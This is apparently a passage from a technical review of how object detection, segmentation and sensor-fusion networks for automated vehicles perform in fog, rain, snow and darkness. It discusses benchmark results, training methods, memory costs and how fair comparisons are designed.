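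| DETR | 0.280 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 0.192 | 0.686 |

Every detector performed worst at night. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, but its confidence values were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. The three YOLO networks had calibration errors below 0.022 in every condition.

The size of the night loss depends heavily on a small number of buses and trucks. The night images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people, but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and each class makes up a quarter of the mAP50. Each of the three YOLO networks found 5 of the 22 trucks, so finding one more would have raised its truck recall by 4.5 percentage points. YOLO11m's score at night fell by 91 percent for trucks and 78 percent for buses, compared with 35 percent for people and 22 percent for cars. If the average includes only cars and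 people, YOLO11m's night loss shrinks from 54 to 27 percent. The losses of all five detectors then lie between 27 and 39 percent, which still makes night the worst condition by a wide margin.

Faster R-CNN's advantage over YOLO11m nearly disappears when only cars and people are counted. Averaged over the four conditions, Faster R-CNN retained 88.2 percent of its score in clear conditions and YOLO11m retained 87.6 percent. The apparent robustness of Faster R-CNN's two-stage design comes almost entirely from the buses and trucks.

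Fog harmed detection more than the table suggests. In fog, all five detectors lost 9 to 13 percent of their score for detecting people. Higher scores for buses offset this, but the fog images contain only 23 buses. Mahin and colleagues also record any improvement as a loss of zero, which hides that Faster R-CNN scored 7 percent higher in fog than in clear weather.

DETR scored 0.280 in clear weather, less than half the score of the smallest YOLO network. It was probably undertrained, because it usually needs much longer training than the other designs, and here each network got the same 100 passes through the data at the same learning rate. Its result is therefore weak evidence about transformers.

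The change of dataset remains the most serious problem, because the clear images are American and the bad-weather images are Swiss, taken with a different camera. In rain, the detectors lost 51 to 68 percent of their score for buses but only 6 to 15 percent for cars. Differences in appearance between Swiss and American buses are at least as plausible a cause as the rain, which would not obviously hide a bus so much better than a car. Small numbers are a weaker explanation here than at night, because the rain set contains 200 buses. Mahin and colleagues could have measured the effect of the change of country by drawing boxes on ACDC's clear images of the same routes and testing the detectors on those. They also list 1,661 rain images, where the original ACDC has 1,000, and don't explain the difference.

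The change of dataset matters less when comparing two detectors, because it affects both. YOLOv8n and YOLOv8m share a design but have about 3 million and 26 million weights, which take up roughly 13 and 104 megabytes in FP32. The larger network led by 0.068 in clear weather and by 0.064 on ACDC, so the two lost nearly the same amount. The small network retained slightly less of its clear-weather score, 72.6 percent against 74.8, but each network was trained only once, so the difference of 2.2 percentage points could be chance. The small network did clearly worse in rain and at night but not in snow. YOLOv8n was also designed to be small, so its result doesn't apply to a pruned or quantized large network.

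### When bad weather makes the scene easier

Bijelic and colleagues trained one detector design on clear recordings, separately for each sensor, and tested it on cars in different weather. These are the AP scores at their medium difficulty:

| Sensor | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| LiDAR | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |

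LiDAR's score fell by more than half in dense fog, as expected from the physics. Radar's score was 59 percent higher in dense fog than in clear air, an increase that fog itself can't cause. Bijelic and colleagues attribute it to simpler scenes, with fewer vehicles on the road and longer gaps between them, so fewer cars are partly hidden behind others.

The radar score therefore works as a rough control. If it rises, the scenes have become easier for the camera as well as the radar. The camera's score stayed steady probably because the easier scenes offset a real loss from the fog. The size of that loss is unknown, because scenes that are much easier for a weak radar detector may be only slightly easier for a good camera detector.

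### Better LiDAR detection in heavier snow

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found a stronger case of the same kind. They created the WADS-3D dataset by adding boxes for 30,104 cars to WADS scans. It has 4,100 frames, two views from each of 2,050 scans. They tested five LiDAR detectors on it, including SECOND, PointPillars and PV-RCNN, all trained on clear-weather scans from KITTI. Because CADC was recorded with a coarser 32-beam scanner, they fine-tuned the detectors on half of its frames before testing them on the other half.

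They sorted the frames by the number of laser points that came from falling snow. To find these points they used two filters. The first is DSOR, the filter by Kurup and Bos. It computes the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbours and deletes the point if this distance is greater than

T = r · d · (μ + s·σ),

where d is the point's distance from the scanner, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neighbour distances over the whole scan, and r and s are constants set by hand. The threshold grows with d because points on real surfaces also lie further apart at long range. The second filter picks out faint echoes, which are typical of snowflakes. Snow made up 9 percent of the points on average in WADS-3D and up to 28 percent in the worst frames.

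On both datasets, AP rose with the amount of falling snow. All five detectors showed this trend on WADS-3D, while on CADC the scores varied more between snowfall groups. The detectors missed fewer cars in the snowier frames, which outweighed any additional false alarms.

Yang and Bos then deleted the snow points and ran the detectors again. On WADS-3D this raised AP by 6.72 percent on average, so the falling snow had been hurting detection. On CADC it barely changed AP. The upward trend remained on both datasets, which means something other than the falling snow was making the cars easier to detect.

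To find out what affected detection, the researchers trained a second model to predict whether a detector would find a given car, based on the car's properties and its surroundings. On WADS-3D, the number of laser points on the car and its distance carried 40 to 50 percent of the weight in the predictions, while the amount of snowfall carried less than 3 percent. On CADC, the number of points carried about 55 percent and the brightness of the echoes 18 percent. However, cars in snowier frames did return more points, with a correlation between snowfall and points per car of 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC.

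These correlations are less reliable than they look. They compare averages over groups of frames, and the published p-values imply only about 10 groups for WADS-3D and 15 for CADC. The groups also aren't fully independent, because CADC consists of 75 short drives on three days, and successive frames of a drive show many of the same cars. If the heaviest snow fell on a street with cars parked close to the road, those cars would return more points because they were closer, even if the snow had no effect. A car at 20 metres returns roughly four times as many points as the same car at 40 metres. Yang and Bos found no significant link between snowfall and distance on WADS-3D, although 10 groups are too few to rule out a moderate one. They don't report this check for CADC.

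Their explanation for the extra points goes beyond what these measurements show. They suggest that snow makes a car bulkier and covers its shiny paint, which reflects much of the laser light away from the scanner, with a rough white surface that scatters the light in all directions. More echoes would then return, especially from surfaces at a steep angle to the beam. They also consider that snowflakes close to a car may be counted as part of it, or that snow may smooth the background so that cars stand out. To support the first explanation, they cite their own separate study of snow-covered and clean vehicles, in which snow increased both the number of points and the strength of the echoes.

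That study makes the mechanism credible, but nobody has recorded which cars in WADS-3D or CADC had snow on them. The mechanism fits the fact that more than two thirds of the car labels in CADC belong to parked cars, on which snow can build up. It fits less well with the echoes from cars, which were fainter on average in both snowy datasets than in KITTI, although this comparison is weak because the three datasets use different scanners. Marking the snow-covered cars in the existing frames and comparing them with bare cars at the same distance would test the mechanism directly.

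Yang and Bos attribute the difference between the two filtering results to the heavier snow and finer scanner in WADS-3D. But the detectors were fine-tuned on winter scenes only for the CADC tests, which may also have made them less sensitive to stray points there.

By contrast, a study by Sun and colleagues, cited by Yang and Bos, found that vehicle detection fell by up to 50 percent in heavy snow. The study pooled four datasets from different scanners, so some of the drop may come from the change of scanner.

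### What a fair test has to hold fixed

Recorded data can reveal effects that nobody has thought to simulate. The filtering test on WADS-3D supports the simulations' assumption that falling snow harms detection, but a simulation that puts no snow on the cars and leaves the traffic unchanged can't predict the upward trend in AP. Recordings also show that the effect of weather differs by class. When DeepLabv3+ networks were each trained and tested on a single ACDC condition, scores for road and pavement were lowest in snow, where the two look alike, and scores for people and bicycles were lowest in fog.

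Researchers can attribute a difference in score to the weather only if the clear and bad-weather recordings match in other respects. Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) built such a set, CADC+, in *How Hard is Snow?* by adding clear drives to CADC. It has 74 pairs of drives, recorded with the same vehicle in the same season and on similar roads. *CADC++*, the thesis on this work, describes clear drives on the same roads and around the same days, with a similar mix of objects. Aksoy (2026) announced a larger set of 22,000 samples from Finland in *Release of Snowy Scenes*, but all of them show snowy conditions, so a clear baseline would have to come from elsewhere.

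Tang and colleagues argue against the easier alternative of deleting the snow from a snowy scan and treating the result as a clear one. In its original tests, the DSOR filter removed 95.6 percent of the snow points, but about a third of the points it removed were not snow. Beyond 20 metres it deleted treetops, poles and power lines. *IDSOR* (2026) reports that DSOR erased the signal towers at a railway crossing. A filtered scan also still shows snow-covered roads and cars. Deleting real points is a weakness of Yang and Bos's filtering test too, since losing points on distant cars may have cancelled part of the benefit of removing snowflakes. Mistaking real objects for snow may also affect their snowfall groups, because a street with many thin branches could be classed as snowy, although the second filter should reduce this error.

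Carefully paired images can still differ in how the camera was mounted. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the ACDC camera outside the windscreen for the clear and night drives but behind it for fog, rain and snow, so a comparison of clear and rainy images from the same street includes the effect of the glass. Tests also need to separate the effects of falling snow from those of snow on the ground. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) does this in part by dividing the CADC drives according to whether snow covered the road. Pitropov and colleagues counted 57 drives on snow-covered roads and 18 on bare ones.

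Some things that vary with the weather should not be held fixed. Matching cars by distance, size and viewing angle is sensible, because snow doesn't determine where a car is parked. Matching them by the number of laser points would be a mistake if snow on the bodywork adds points, because it would remove part of the effect being studied. Whether to match traffic density depends on the purpose. A comparison of two networks needs the same scenes for both, but an estimate of how often a vehicle will miss a car in a real snowstorm should keep the thinner traffic that snowstorms bring.

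## Training methods and their effect on robustness

Training on labelled bad-weather images recovered much of DeepLabv3+'s lost accuracy on ACDC without adding any weights to the network. Better training is an attractive way to gain robustness in a vehicle with little free memory, because the extra work happens on a server before the network goes into the car. Labelling such images is slow, so most of the methods in this section either simulate the weather or use labels generated by another network. Some of them leave extra parts in the finished network, which can increase its memory use in the car.

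### Training on simulated fog

The software that turns clear test images into foggy ones can do the same for training images, and the labels of the clear image still apply. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, also make use of the clear original. They attach a small "guidance" encoder to an ordinary segmentation network and train the two together:

1. A foggy image goes through both networks. A gate computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and the segmentation network adds the guidance features, multiplied by these weights, to its own.
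2. A decoder tries to rebuild the clear image from the guidance features. Its errors push the encoder to keep what describes the scene and discard what describes the fog.
3. The fog density β rises in stages from 0.005 to 0.02 per metre. (Other schedules order the training data by how sensitive the network is to each corruption.)
4. After training, the decoder goes, but the guidance encoder and the gates stay.

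The loss combines the segmentation error L_seg and the reconstruction error L_rec:

L = L_seg / σ_seg² + L_rec / σ_rec² + log σ_seg² + log σ_rec²

The two σ values are learned along with the network's weights. A task whose error stays large gets a larger σ, so it counts for less in the total loss. The logarithmic terms stop σ from growing without limit.

Leta and colleagues trained three versions of BiSeNetV2, a small real-time network, to separate the effect of the reconstruction task from that of the added encoder. The ACDC column gives the mIoU after further training on ACDC's labelled images.

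| Version of BiSeNetV2 | Weights in use (millions) | Mean mIoU in simulated fog | mIoU on ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.36 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| With guidance, no reconstruction | 5.22 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| With guidance and reconstruction | 5.22 | 75.4 | 73.6 |

The last two versions are the same size in use, so the reconstruction task added 8.7 points in simulated fog and 6.6 on real images without increasing memory use. The guidance encoder, however, raised BiSeNetV2's memory use from 51 to 58 megabytes on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, and lowered its speed from 94 to 83 frames per second. It added 10 to 22 megabytes for three other networks. For a fifth, TopFormer-B, measured memory fell from 76 to 63 megabytes even though the encoder added weights, so differences of this size may partly reflect how the software allocates memory.

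Two of the results are odd and should be replicated. Leta and colleagues also widened BiSeNetV2 to the same 5.22 million weights and trained it on the same fog without guidance. It scored 70.4 on clear images but only 56.9 in the densest fog, a large gap for a network trained on that fog. The guided networks' scores are also oddly similar. The five base networks scored between 69.1 and 77.8 on clear images without guidance, but with it they all scored between 76.7 and 76.9 on clear images and between 74.1 and 74.3 in dense fog.

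### Labels from a slowly averaged teacher

Real bad-weather images are cheap to record as long as nobody has to label them. DAFormer, which Hoyer, Dai and Van Gool published in 2022, is the starting point for most current methods that train on such images. It uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher:

1. The student trains on labelled clear images, here from Cityscapes.
2. The teacher doesn't train directly. After every step its weights φ move slightly towards the student's weights θ: φ ← 0.999·φ + 0.001·θ.
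3. The teacher labels an unlabelled bad-weather image by assigning the most likely class to each pixel.
4. The software cuts regions of some classes out of a clear image, with their true labels, and pastes them into the bad-weather image.
5. The student trains on the mixture. The pasted pixels count fully. The others count with a weight w, the share of pixels on which the teacher's confidence exceeds a threshold.

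With the factor 0.999, the teacher is roughly an average of the student's last thousand versions. A mistake that the student picks up in one step therefore barely affects the labels it receives in the next. Only one of the two networks goes into the vehicle, so the procedure adds nothing to memory in use. (Adaptation that continues while the vehicle drives is a different case and does need memory.)

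Researchers compare these methods by training on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images, then testing on ACDC's test set. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the current best score in *ICM*. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) and *Ultra* (2026) both build on HRDA, a successor to DAFormer.

| Method | Year | mIoU on ACDC |
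|---|---|---|
| DAFormer | 2022 | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 2022 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 2023 | 70.4 |
| WA²Net | 2025 | 73.8 |
| *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning* | March 2026 | 72.9 |
| *Ultra* | August 2026 | 73.0 |
| ICM | September 2026 | 75.7 |

A network trained without any bad-weather labels scored 75.7, higher than the 70.0 that DeepLabv3+ reached when trained with them. The highest score that Leta and colleagues list for training with full labels is 78.4, from a network with more than 320 million weights.

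The largest improvement in the table, from DAFormer to HRDA, is not due to training alone. HRDA combines a wide low-resolution view of the scene with detailed high-resolution crops during both training and inference, which requires extra computation and memory for feature maps. The networks are also large. DAFormer has 84 million weights, about 16 times as many as the guided BiSeNetV2, and they take up 168 megabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers.

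The ICM network also has some weak classes despite its high average. It scores higher than WA²Net for people (77.2 against 72.8) and riders (60.4 against 50.2), but lower for road (90.2 against 94.5) and sky (77.4 against 95.6). A planner that uses segmentation to find free space might work better with the older WA²Net.

Darkness limits this approach. *CoPT* (2025) reports scores of 53.8 for DAFormer and 55.9 for HRDA on Dark Zurich, a set of night images, so HRDA's lead is only about 2 points, compared with 12.6 on ACDC. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that their method also works less well in deep darkness, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart. If the teacher confuses two classes, the student learns the same confusion, and slow averaging only removes errors that vary from step to step.

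### Augmentation and consistency

Data augmentation means altering training images at random so that the network depends less on details of their appearance. The best-known version aimed at corruption is AugMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2019). It sends an image through several short chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, then averages the results with random weights and blends the average with the original. The operations deliberately exclude the benchmark's own corruptions. The network processes the original and two such mixtures, and a consistency loss penalises disagreement between its three predictions p₀, p₁ and p₂:

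JS = ⅓ · [KL(p₀‖m) + KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₂‖m)],

where m is the mean of the three predictions and KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c) measures how far a prediction q departs from p, summed over the classes c.

AugMix was designed for whole-image classification. ICM applies a related idea to segmentation under the averaged teacher. It divides each image into 64 patches and, for classes such as road, sky or vegetation, ranks the patches by the margin between the teacher's two highest class scores. It then copies pixels from the half of a class's patches with larger margins over pixels of the same class in the other half, so the labels stay the same. For example, a patch of clearly visible road may replace a patch of snowy road. ICM leaves objects such as cars and people unchanged because their shape matters more.

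The consistency loss is KL(p_clean‖p_mixed), averaged over the pixels of these classes. Suppose the network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.9 for road and 0.1 for pavement in the original image, but 0.6 and 0.4 in the mixed one. The loss for that pixel is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero if the two predictions agreed. A second, ordinary loss compares the prediction on the mixed image with the labels.

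Li, Liu and colleagues tested each part on a DAFormer baseline, with three training runs per version. These are the results on ACDC's validation images:

| Version | mIoU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.6 | 0.6 |
| Mixing, consistency loss only | 63.4 | 1.3 |
| Mixing, ordinary loss only | 64.3 | 1.1 |
| Mixing, both losses | 64.5 | 0.7 |
| Mixing between different classes, ordinary loss | 60.5 | 0.2 |

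Adding the consistency loss to the ordinary loss gained only 0.2 points, much less than the variation between runs. Most of the gain came from training on altered images with suitable labels, but mixing images in ways that changed the scene's content was harmful. Applying the method only to clear images gained 0.4 points, which is within the noise, while applying it only to bad-weather images gained 1.6. None of these training changes increases the memory the network needs when deployed.

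### Large pre-trained models

ICM's record score of 75.7 is due more to its pre-trained backbone than to its mixing. The network uses DINOv3, a family of image encoders that Meta trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. When Li, Liu and colleagues put the same encoder into the older method MIC, their own additions raised the score by 1.3 to 2.0 points. By that measure, MIC with DINOv3 would score about 74 on the test set, so the new backbone accounts for roughly 3.3 to 4 points of ICM's 5.3-point lead over the original MIC. The mixing also helps with the older backbone, MiT-B5, where it raised a retrained MIC from 65.0 to 66.5 on the validation images.

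Better pre-training does not require a bigger network. The DINOv3 encoder here is a ConvNeXt-Base with about 89 million weights, slightly more than MiT-B5's roughly 82 million. Pre-training on a billion images does not increase the memory the weights need, although the two designs can still use different amounts of memory for feature maps.

Pre-training on varied images can also provide much of a network's robustness before any adaptation. *FRIEREN* (2025) describes a pre-trained network that scored 81.9 on Cityscapes and 61.9 on ACDC without training on ACDC images, while DAFormer scored 55.4 on ACDC with adaptation. Training the network on labels it generated itself, with a consistency loss and guidance from CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, raised its ACDC score to 66.1. CLIP was used only during training, so it takes up no memory in the vehicle. The experiment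 tested these additions together, so CLIP's share of the 4.2-point gain is unknown.

In 3D detection, the question is whether RoboDistill, the LiDAR and camera detector by Song and colleagues, can do without its large image model once training is over. The name suggests so, since distillation normally leaves a small network behind. During training, class predictions from the image branch, built on SAM, do serve as targets for the LiDAR branch:

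L = α · w · τ² · KL(softmax(T/τ) ‖ softmax(S/τ)) + (1 − α) · L_CE,

where T and S are the raw outputs of the image branch and the LiDAR branch, L_CE is the ordinary loss on the true labels, and α is 0.5. The temperature τ, set to 4, makes the targets less extreme, so they also show which classes the teacher considers similar. The factor w shrinks to zero as the teacher's probabilities approach an even spread over the classes. This keeps a teacher confused by fog from misleading the LiDAR branch.

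In use, however, the detector combines features from both branches, so the SAM encoder cannot be removed after training. Adding it cut the speed on a data-centre graphics card from 10.8 to 4.0 frames per second, and the remaining modules reduced it to 3.0. The full version's weights take up 200 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Song and colleagues list the use of SAM only during training as future work.

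More than half of the gain depends on the encoder's extra pre-training on the benchmark's own corruptions, as the KITTI-C scores in simulated rain suggested. In snow, the base detector scored 34.8. A frozen SAM encoder raised the score to 45.2, and a fine-tuned one raised it to 58.0. The full version, which adds the extra pre-training, scored 85.5.

RoboDistill's LiDAR-only version scored 63.9 in simulated fog on nuScenes-C, about one point below its clean score, while CenterPoint fell to 43.8. If the image teacher made the LiDAR branch this robust, a vehicle could get the same robustness without holding an image encoder in memory. Testing this would require training the same LiDAR branch without the teacher, a comparison that Song and colleagues don't report.

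### Are larger networks more robust at the same clean accuracy?

Larger networks usually score higher in bad weather, but they also score higher in good weather. A small memory budget is costlier if size brings additional robustness beyond that. No experiment discussed here trains a small and a large version of one design to equal clean accuracy and then compares them in bad weather. The scores that Leta and colleagues collected for other segmentation networks allow a rough comparison:

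| Network | Weights (millions) | Clear mIoU | Dense simulated fog | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet-23s | 5.7 | 77.8 | 56.1 | 72% |
| SeaFormer-B | 8.6 | 77.7 | 64.6 | 83% |
| DeepLabv3+ (ResNet-101) | 62.7 | 79.6 | 61.6 | 77% |
| SegFormer (MiT-B4) | 64.1 | 81.0 | 62.3 | 77% |
| Mask2Former (Swin-B) | 107 | 83.5 | 70.8 | 85% |

DDRNet-23s and SeaFormer-B are both small and have nearly the same score in clear weather, but they differ by 8.5 points in dense fog. SeaFormer-B also beats SegFormer in fog with less than a seventh as many weights. The largest network is still the best in this group, but the difference between designs of similar size is as large as most of the differences between small and large ones. The networks also differ in training and pre-training, and fog is the only bad condition tested, so the table can't show how much robustness each extra megabyte adds.

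Widening a network without otherwise changing its design had a small effect. DDRNet-23s grew from 5.7 to 7.7 million weights and gained 0.4 points on clear images and 1.7 in dense fog. BiSeNetV2 grew by 55 percent and gained 1.3 points on clear images and 2.7 in dense fog. Training the widened networks on simulated fog may have contributed to these gains, so the effect of width alone is probably no larger. Still, the larger gains in fog suggest that size gives a small advantage there.

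Of the two YOLOv8 detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, the medium version kept slightly more of its clear-weather score than the small one. Counting only cars and people reduces the difference to 1.3 percentage points (87.2 percent for the medium version and 85.9 percent for the small one). In the COCO tests by Michaelis and colleagues, a much larger backbone improved scores on clean and corrupted images by almost equal amounts.

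On this evidence, the main drawback of a small network is lower accuracy in all weather, with a modest extra loss in bad weather. A poor choice of small design can reduce accuracy more than the smaller size itself does. None of this evidence covers pruned or quantized networks.

### From trained weather to untrained weather

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (Li, Geng et al., 2026) tested whether gains carry over to unseen weather by leaving some types or severities of weather out of training. The study used K-Radar, a dataset of real drives in seven weather conditions, recorded with LiDAR and 4D radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. For the simulated tests, the researchers corrupted the LiDAR data using *Robo3D*'s methods.

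Comparing two of their experiments shows what a detector learns from each kind of simulated weather. These are the average precision scores, out of 100, of the detector L4DR for cars in the bird's-eye view:

| Simulated weather in training | Light fog | Heavy fog | Light snow | Heavy snow | Light wet ground | Heavy wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 64.4 | 31.5 | 21.4 | 22.4 | 72.2 | 69.1 |
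| Light fog, snow and wet ground | 65.6 | 35.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

In tests with simulated snow, adding light snow to the training data raised one detector's score by about 13 points in light snow and about 12 in heavy snow. The other four detectors gained between 7 and 17 points in the same two conditions. Training on fog was a poor substitute for training on either kind of snow. Wet ground had little effect, probably because it removes lidar points from the road but leaves most of those on the cars.

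Real snow didn't follow this pattern. L4DR scored 30.6 in heavy snow after training on normal weather and real light snow. In another experiment, it scored 31.7 after training on normal weather, rain and sleet, but no snow. Rain and sleet are K-Radar's most common kinds of bad weather, so the second training set may have contained more bad-weather data. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that training on light snow will make a detector robust in heavy snow.

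L4DR also did worse in real weather after training on simulated weather than after training on recordings. Averaged over K-Radar's six conditions other than normal weather, it scored 56.1 after training on the three simulated kinds and 65.4 after training on real rain and sleet. The comparison favours the recordings somewhat, because rain and sleet are two of the six test conditions. L4DR scored 50.6 after training on simulated light fog alone, and all four detectors tested this way scored 4.6 to 7.6 points higher with three simulated kinds than with one. More varied simulation therefore seems to help in real weather. The test doesn't show how much simulation helps compared with none, because it didn't include a detector trained only on normal weather.

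Li, Geng and colleagues propose a refinement method that targets weather not seen in training. It uses radar data to make degraded LiDAR features resemble those from normal weather. On the same detector, it gained 6.7 points in unseen weather and 2.6 in weather seen in training. However, it has to run in the vehicle, and it raised peak memory from 471 to 574 mebibytes and more than doubled the processing time.

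The guided camera networks trained on simulated fog scored about 74 in the densest version of that fog. The guided BiSeNetV2 scored 53.5 and 50.4 on two sets of real foggy images, Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving. The real images also come from other streets and cameras, so the drop of more than 20 points isn't due to the fog alone. The guided BiSeNetV2 beat the best earlier methods by 6.7 points on Foggy Zurich but by only 0.5 on Foggy Driving. Some of those methods had trained on unlabelled images from Foggy Zurich. Neither comparison includes an unguided BiSeNetV2, which would show how much of the result comes from guidance.

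Training on several real conditions at once also worked better than training on one. Leta and colleagues found that networks trained on all of ACDC did better in every condition than networks trained only on the test condition, by up to 12 points at night. The gain at night may come from training on fog, rain and snow, or simply from having more data, since ACDC has only about 400 training images per condition and the jointly trained networks had four times as many. Training on 100 images of each condition would show whether the benefit comes from the variety or from the extra images.

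## Added sensors and added computation while driving

Better training costs no memory in the car, but it can't recover information that the sensor never recorded, such as laser echoes lost in fog. Engineers can compensate by adding a sensor that the fog affects less, by repairing the data before detection, or by adjusting the network to the conditions it meets on the road. All of these take memory or computing time in the vehicle, and many papers report only the computing time. (Running several networks side by side, as an ensemble, also has a run-time cost, but its main use is with unfamiliar objects.)

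### How a network merges its sensors

A fusion network can combine its sensors at several stages. Some networks attach image features to individual LiDAR points. Others find candidate boxes first and then gather evidence for each box from both sensors. The most common approach today merges everything in a bird's-eye-view grid. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, describe how BEVFusion, the combined detector from Dong and colleagues' tests, does this:

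1. An image network turns each of the six camera images into a feature map.
2. For each position in the map, the network predicts how likely the object there is to be at each of a list of distances. It then places a copy of the features at every distance along the line of sight, multiplied by that probability.
3. A second network sorts the LiDAR points into voxels and extracts features from them.
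4. The software adds up each set of 3D features vertically, which leaves one flat grid per sensor.
5. It stacks the two grids, and convolutional layers merge them into one. A detection head predicts the boxes from the result.

If the network gives a car a probability of 0.6 at 20 metres and 0.4 at 25 metres, the car's image features appear in the grid at both distances, at 60 and 40 percent strength. The LiDAR features appear only where the laser hit the car, so they are much better evidence of its position. Radar data can enter the same kind of grid with its own set of channels.

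The grids are small. In a typical configuration with 180 by 180 cells, the camera grid has 80 channels and takes about 5 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, while the LiDAR grid has 256 channels and takes about 17 megabytes. Step 2 can need far more memory if the software stores all the copies of the feature maps before adding them up, which efficient versions avoid. Six feature maps of 32 by 88 positions, copied to 100 distances with 80 channels each, would then occupy about 270 megabytes.

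### When the dominant sensor degrades

Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion on nuScenes with one sensor degraded at a time and without retraining it. For the camera, they blurred parts of each image using the shapes of real dirt patterns. For the LiDAR, they deleted a random share of the points. These are the mAP scores for the LiDAR tests:

| LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR only | LiDAR and clean cameras |
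|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

Adding cameras to LiDAR in BEVFusion raised the score by 3.8 points when the LiDAR was intact and by 16 points when it had lost 90 percent of its data. Blurring the camera images lowered the camera-only version's score from 35.6 to 20.9, but the combined version's only from 68.5 to 65.7. Kumar and colleagues conclude that BEVFusion depends more on LiDAR than on cameras. The sizes of the drops alone don't prove this, because the LiDAR loss and camera blur weren't matched in severity, but the gap between the single-sensor scores on undamaged data also suggests it.

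The LiDAR-only detector mostly lost distant objects. In one example, with 90 percent of the points deleted, it missed an object and found it five samples later, when the object was closer. At nuScenes' two samples per second, that is a delay of 2.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 35 metres. With the cameras added, the network found the object straight away.

Random deletion is a mild test because it leaves some points on most nearby objects. Fog removes distant echoes first and adds false ones, and a sensor fault can blank out a whole sector. Kumar and colleagues also never degraded both sensors together, and they don't report latency or memory use.

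Ding and colleagues, whose network separates shared from sensor-specific features, ran harsher tests on nuScenes. They compared it with BEVFusion and with TransFusion, a detector that finds its candidate boxes in the LiDAR data and then refines them with image features. All three trained on clean data. The mAP scores were:

| Condition | TransFusion | BEVFusion | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
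| Clean | 67.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| 4 of 32 LiDAR beams working | 39.2 | 47.3 | 55.3 |
| 1 of 32 LiDAR beams working | 4.7 | 11.3 | 22.8 |
| LiDAR view cut to 120 degrees | 21.2 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| LiDAR view cut to 90 degrees | 14.7 | 16.4 | 24.6 |
| Heavy fog in camera and LiDAR | 58.0 | 58.9 | 63.9 |
| Heavy snow in camera and LiDAR | 55.9 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, BEVFusion scored 11.3 with one working LiDAR beam and six clean cameras, far below the camera-only version's 35.6. It made similarly poor use of its cameras when Dong and colleagues reduced the LiDAR's field of view.

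TransFusion scored lowest under every LiDAR fault in the table, as expected of a detector that needs LiDAR to propose its boxes. The same design protects it from bad images. When only the cameras were corrupted, it kept 94 percent of its score on clean data, as much as any of the older networks in the comparison.

### Separating and weighting the sensors

Ding and colleagues observe that fog damages an image and a point cloud in different ways, so evidence of a car may survive in one when it is lost in the other. Their network passes the camera and LiDAR grids through a shared encoder, which is trained with two losses. A similarity loss pushes the shared features from the two sensors towards each other, while a difference loss pushes the shared features away from those that only one sensor can supply, such as colour or exact depth.

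An encoder could satisfy both losses by outputting zeros everywhere. To prevent this, training adds a detection head that has to find objects from the shared features alone. Without that head, the network trained with the two losses was less robust than plain BEVFusion, keeping an average of 74.2 percent of its clean score on corrupted data compared with BEVFusion's 77.4 percent.

The network then builds three versions of the grid, one centred on the camera, one on the LiDAR and one on both. A small router predicts a weight for each, and the weights add up to 1:

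F = w_camera · F_camera + w_LiDAR · F_LiDAR + w_both · F_both

If the router works as intended, a damaged LiDAR gets a small weight and does less harm. The complete network kept 81.7 percent of its clean score, compared with 78.2 percent with only feature separation and 78.9 percent with only the new merging step, so most of the benefit came from using the two together.

These changes raised the computation per frame from 115 to 140 billion operations. Speed fell only from 4.0 to 3.9 frames per second on a desktop graphics card, but the test read its data from a hard disk, which may have hidden a larger difference. Ding and colleagues don't report memory use.

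Even this network scored 22.8 with one LiDAR beam, well below the camera-only detector's 35.6. A vehicle that detected the fault and switched to a camera-only detector would probably do better, but it would have to keep some or all of a second detector in memory.

Training a network on a fault can make it more robust without using any more memory in the car. When Ding and colleagues also trained their network with a restricted LiDAR view, its score with a 120-degree view rose from 29.6 to 45.2. The same training narrowed its lead over MetaBEV, another robust fusion network, from 6.3 points to 2.5. For faults that engineers can foresee, this training therefore helped much more than the new architecture. The architecture is more useful for faults that nobody trained for.

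### Using radar to repair LiDAR features

Radar has an obvious appeal in fog because the fog barely weakens it. (Whether automated vehicles need anything besides cameras is a separate dispute, which depends more on driving records.) Radar's low resolution makes it a poor substitute for LiDAR, so Li, Geng and colleagues use it to guide a repair of the LiDAR features instead. Their method is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in steps. It first adds noise to the LiDAR grid F₀:

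F_t = √a_t · F₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where ε is random noise and a_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. A network then receives the noisy grid together with the radar grid and predicts what the LiDAR grid would look like in normal weather. Three such steps produce the final version. Because the process starts from the real LiDAR grid and not from pure noise, it keeps the rough layout of the scene.

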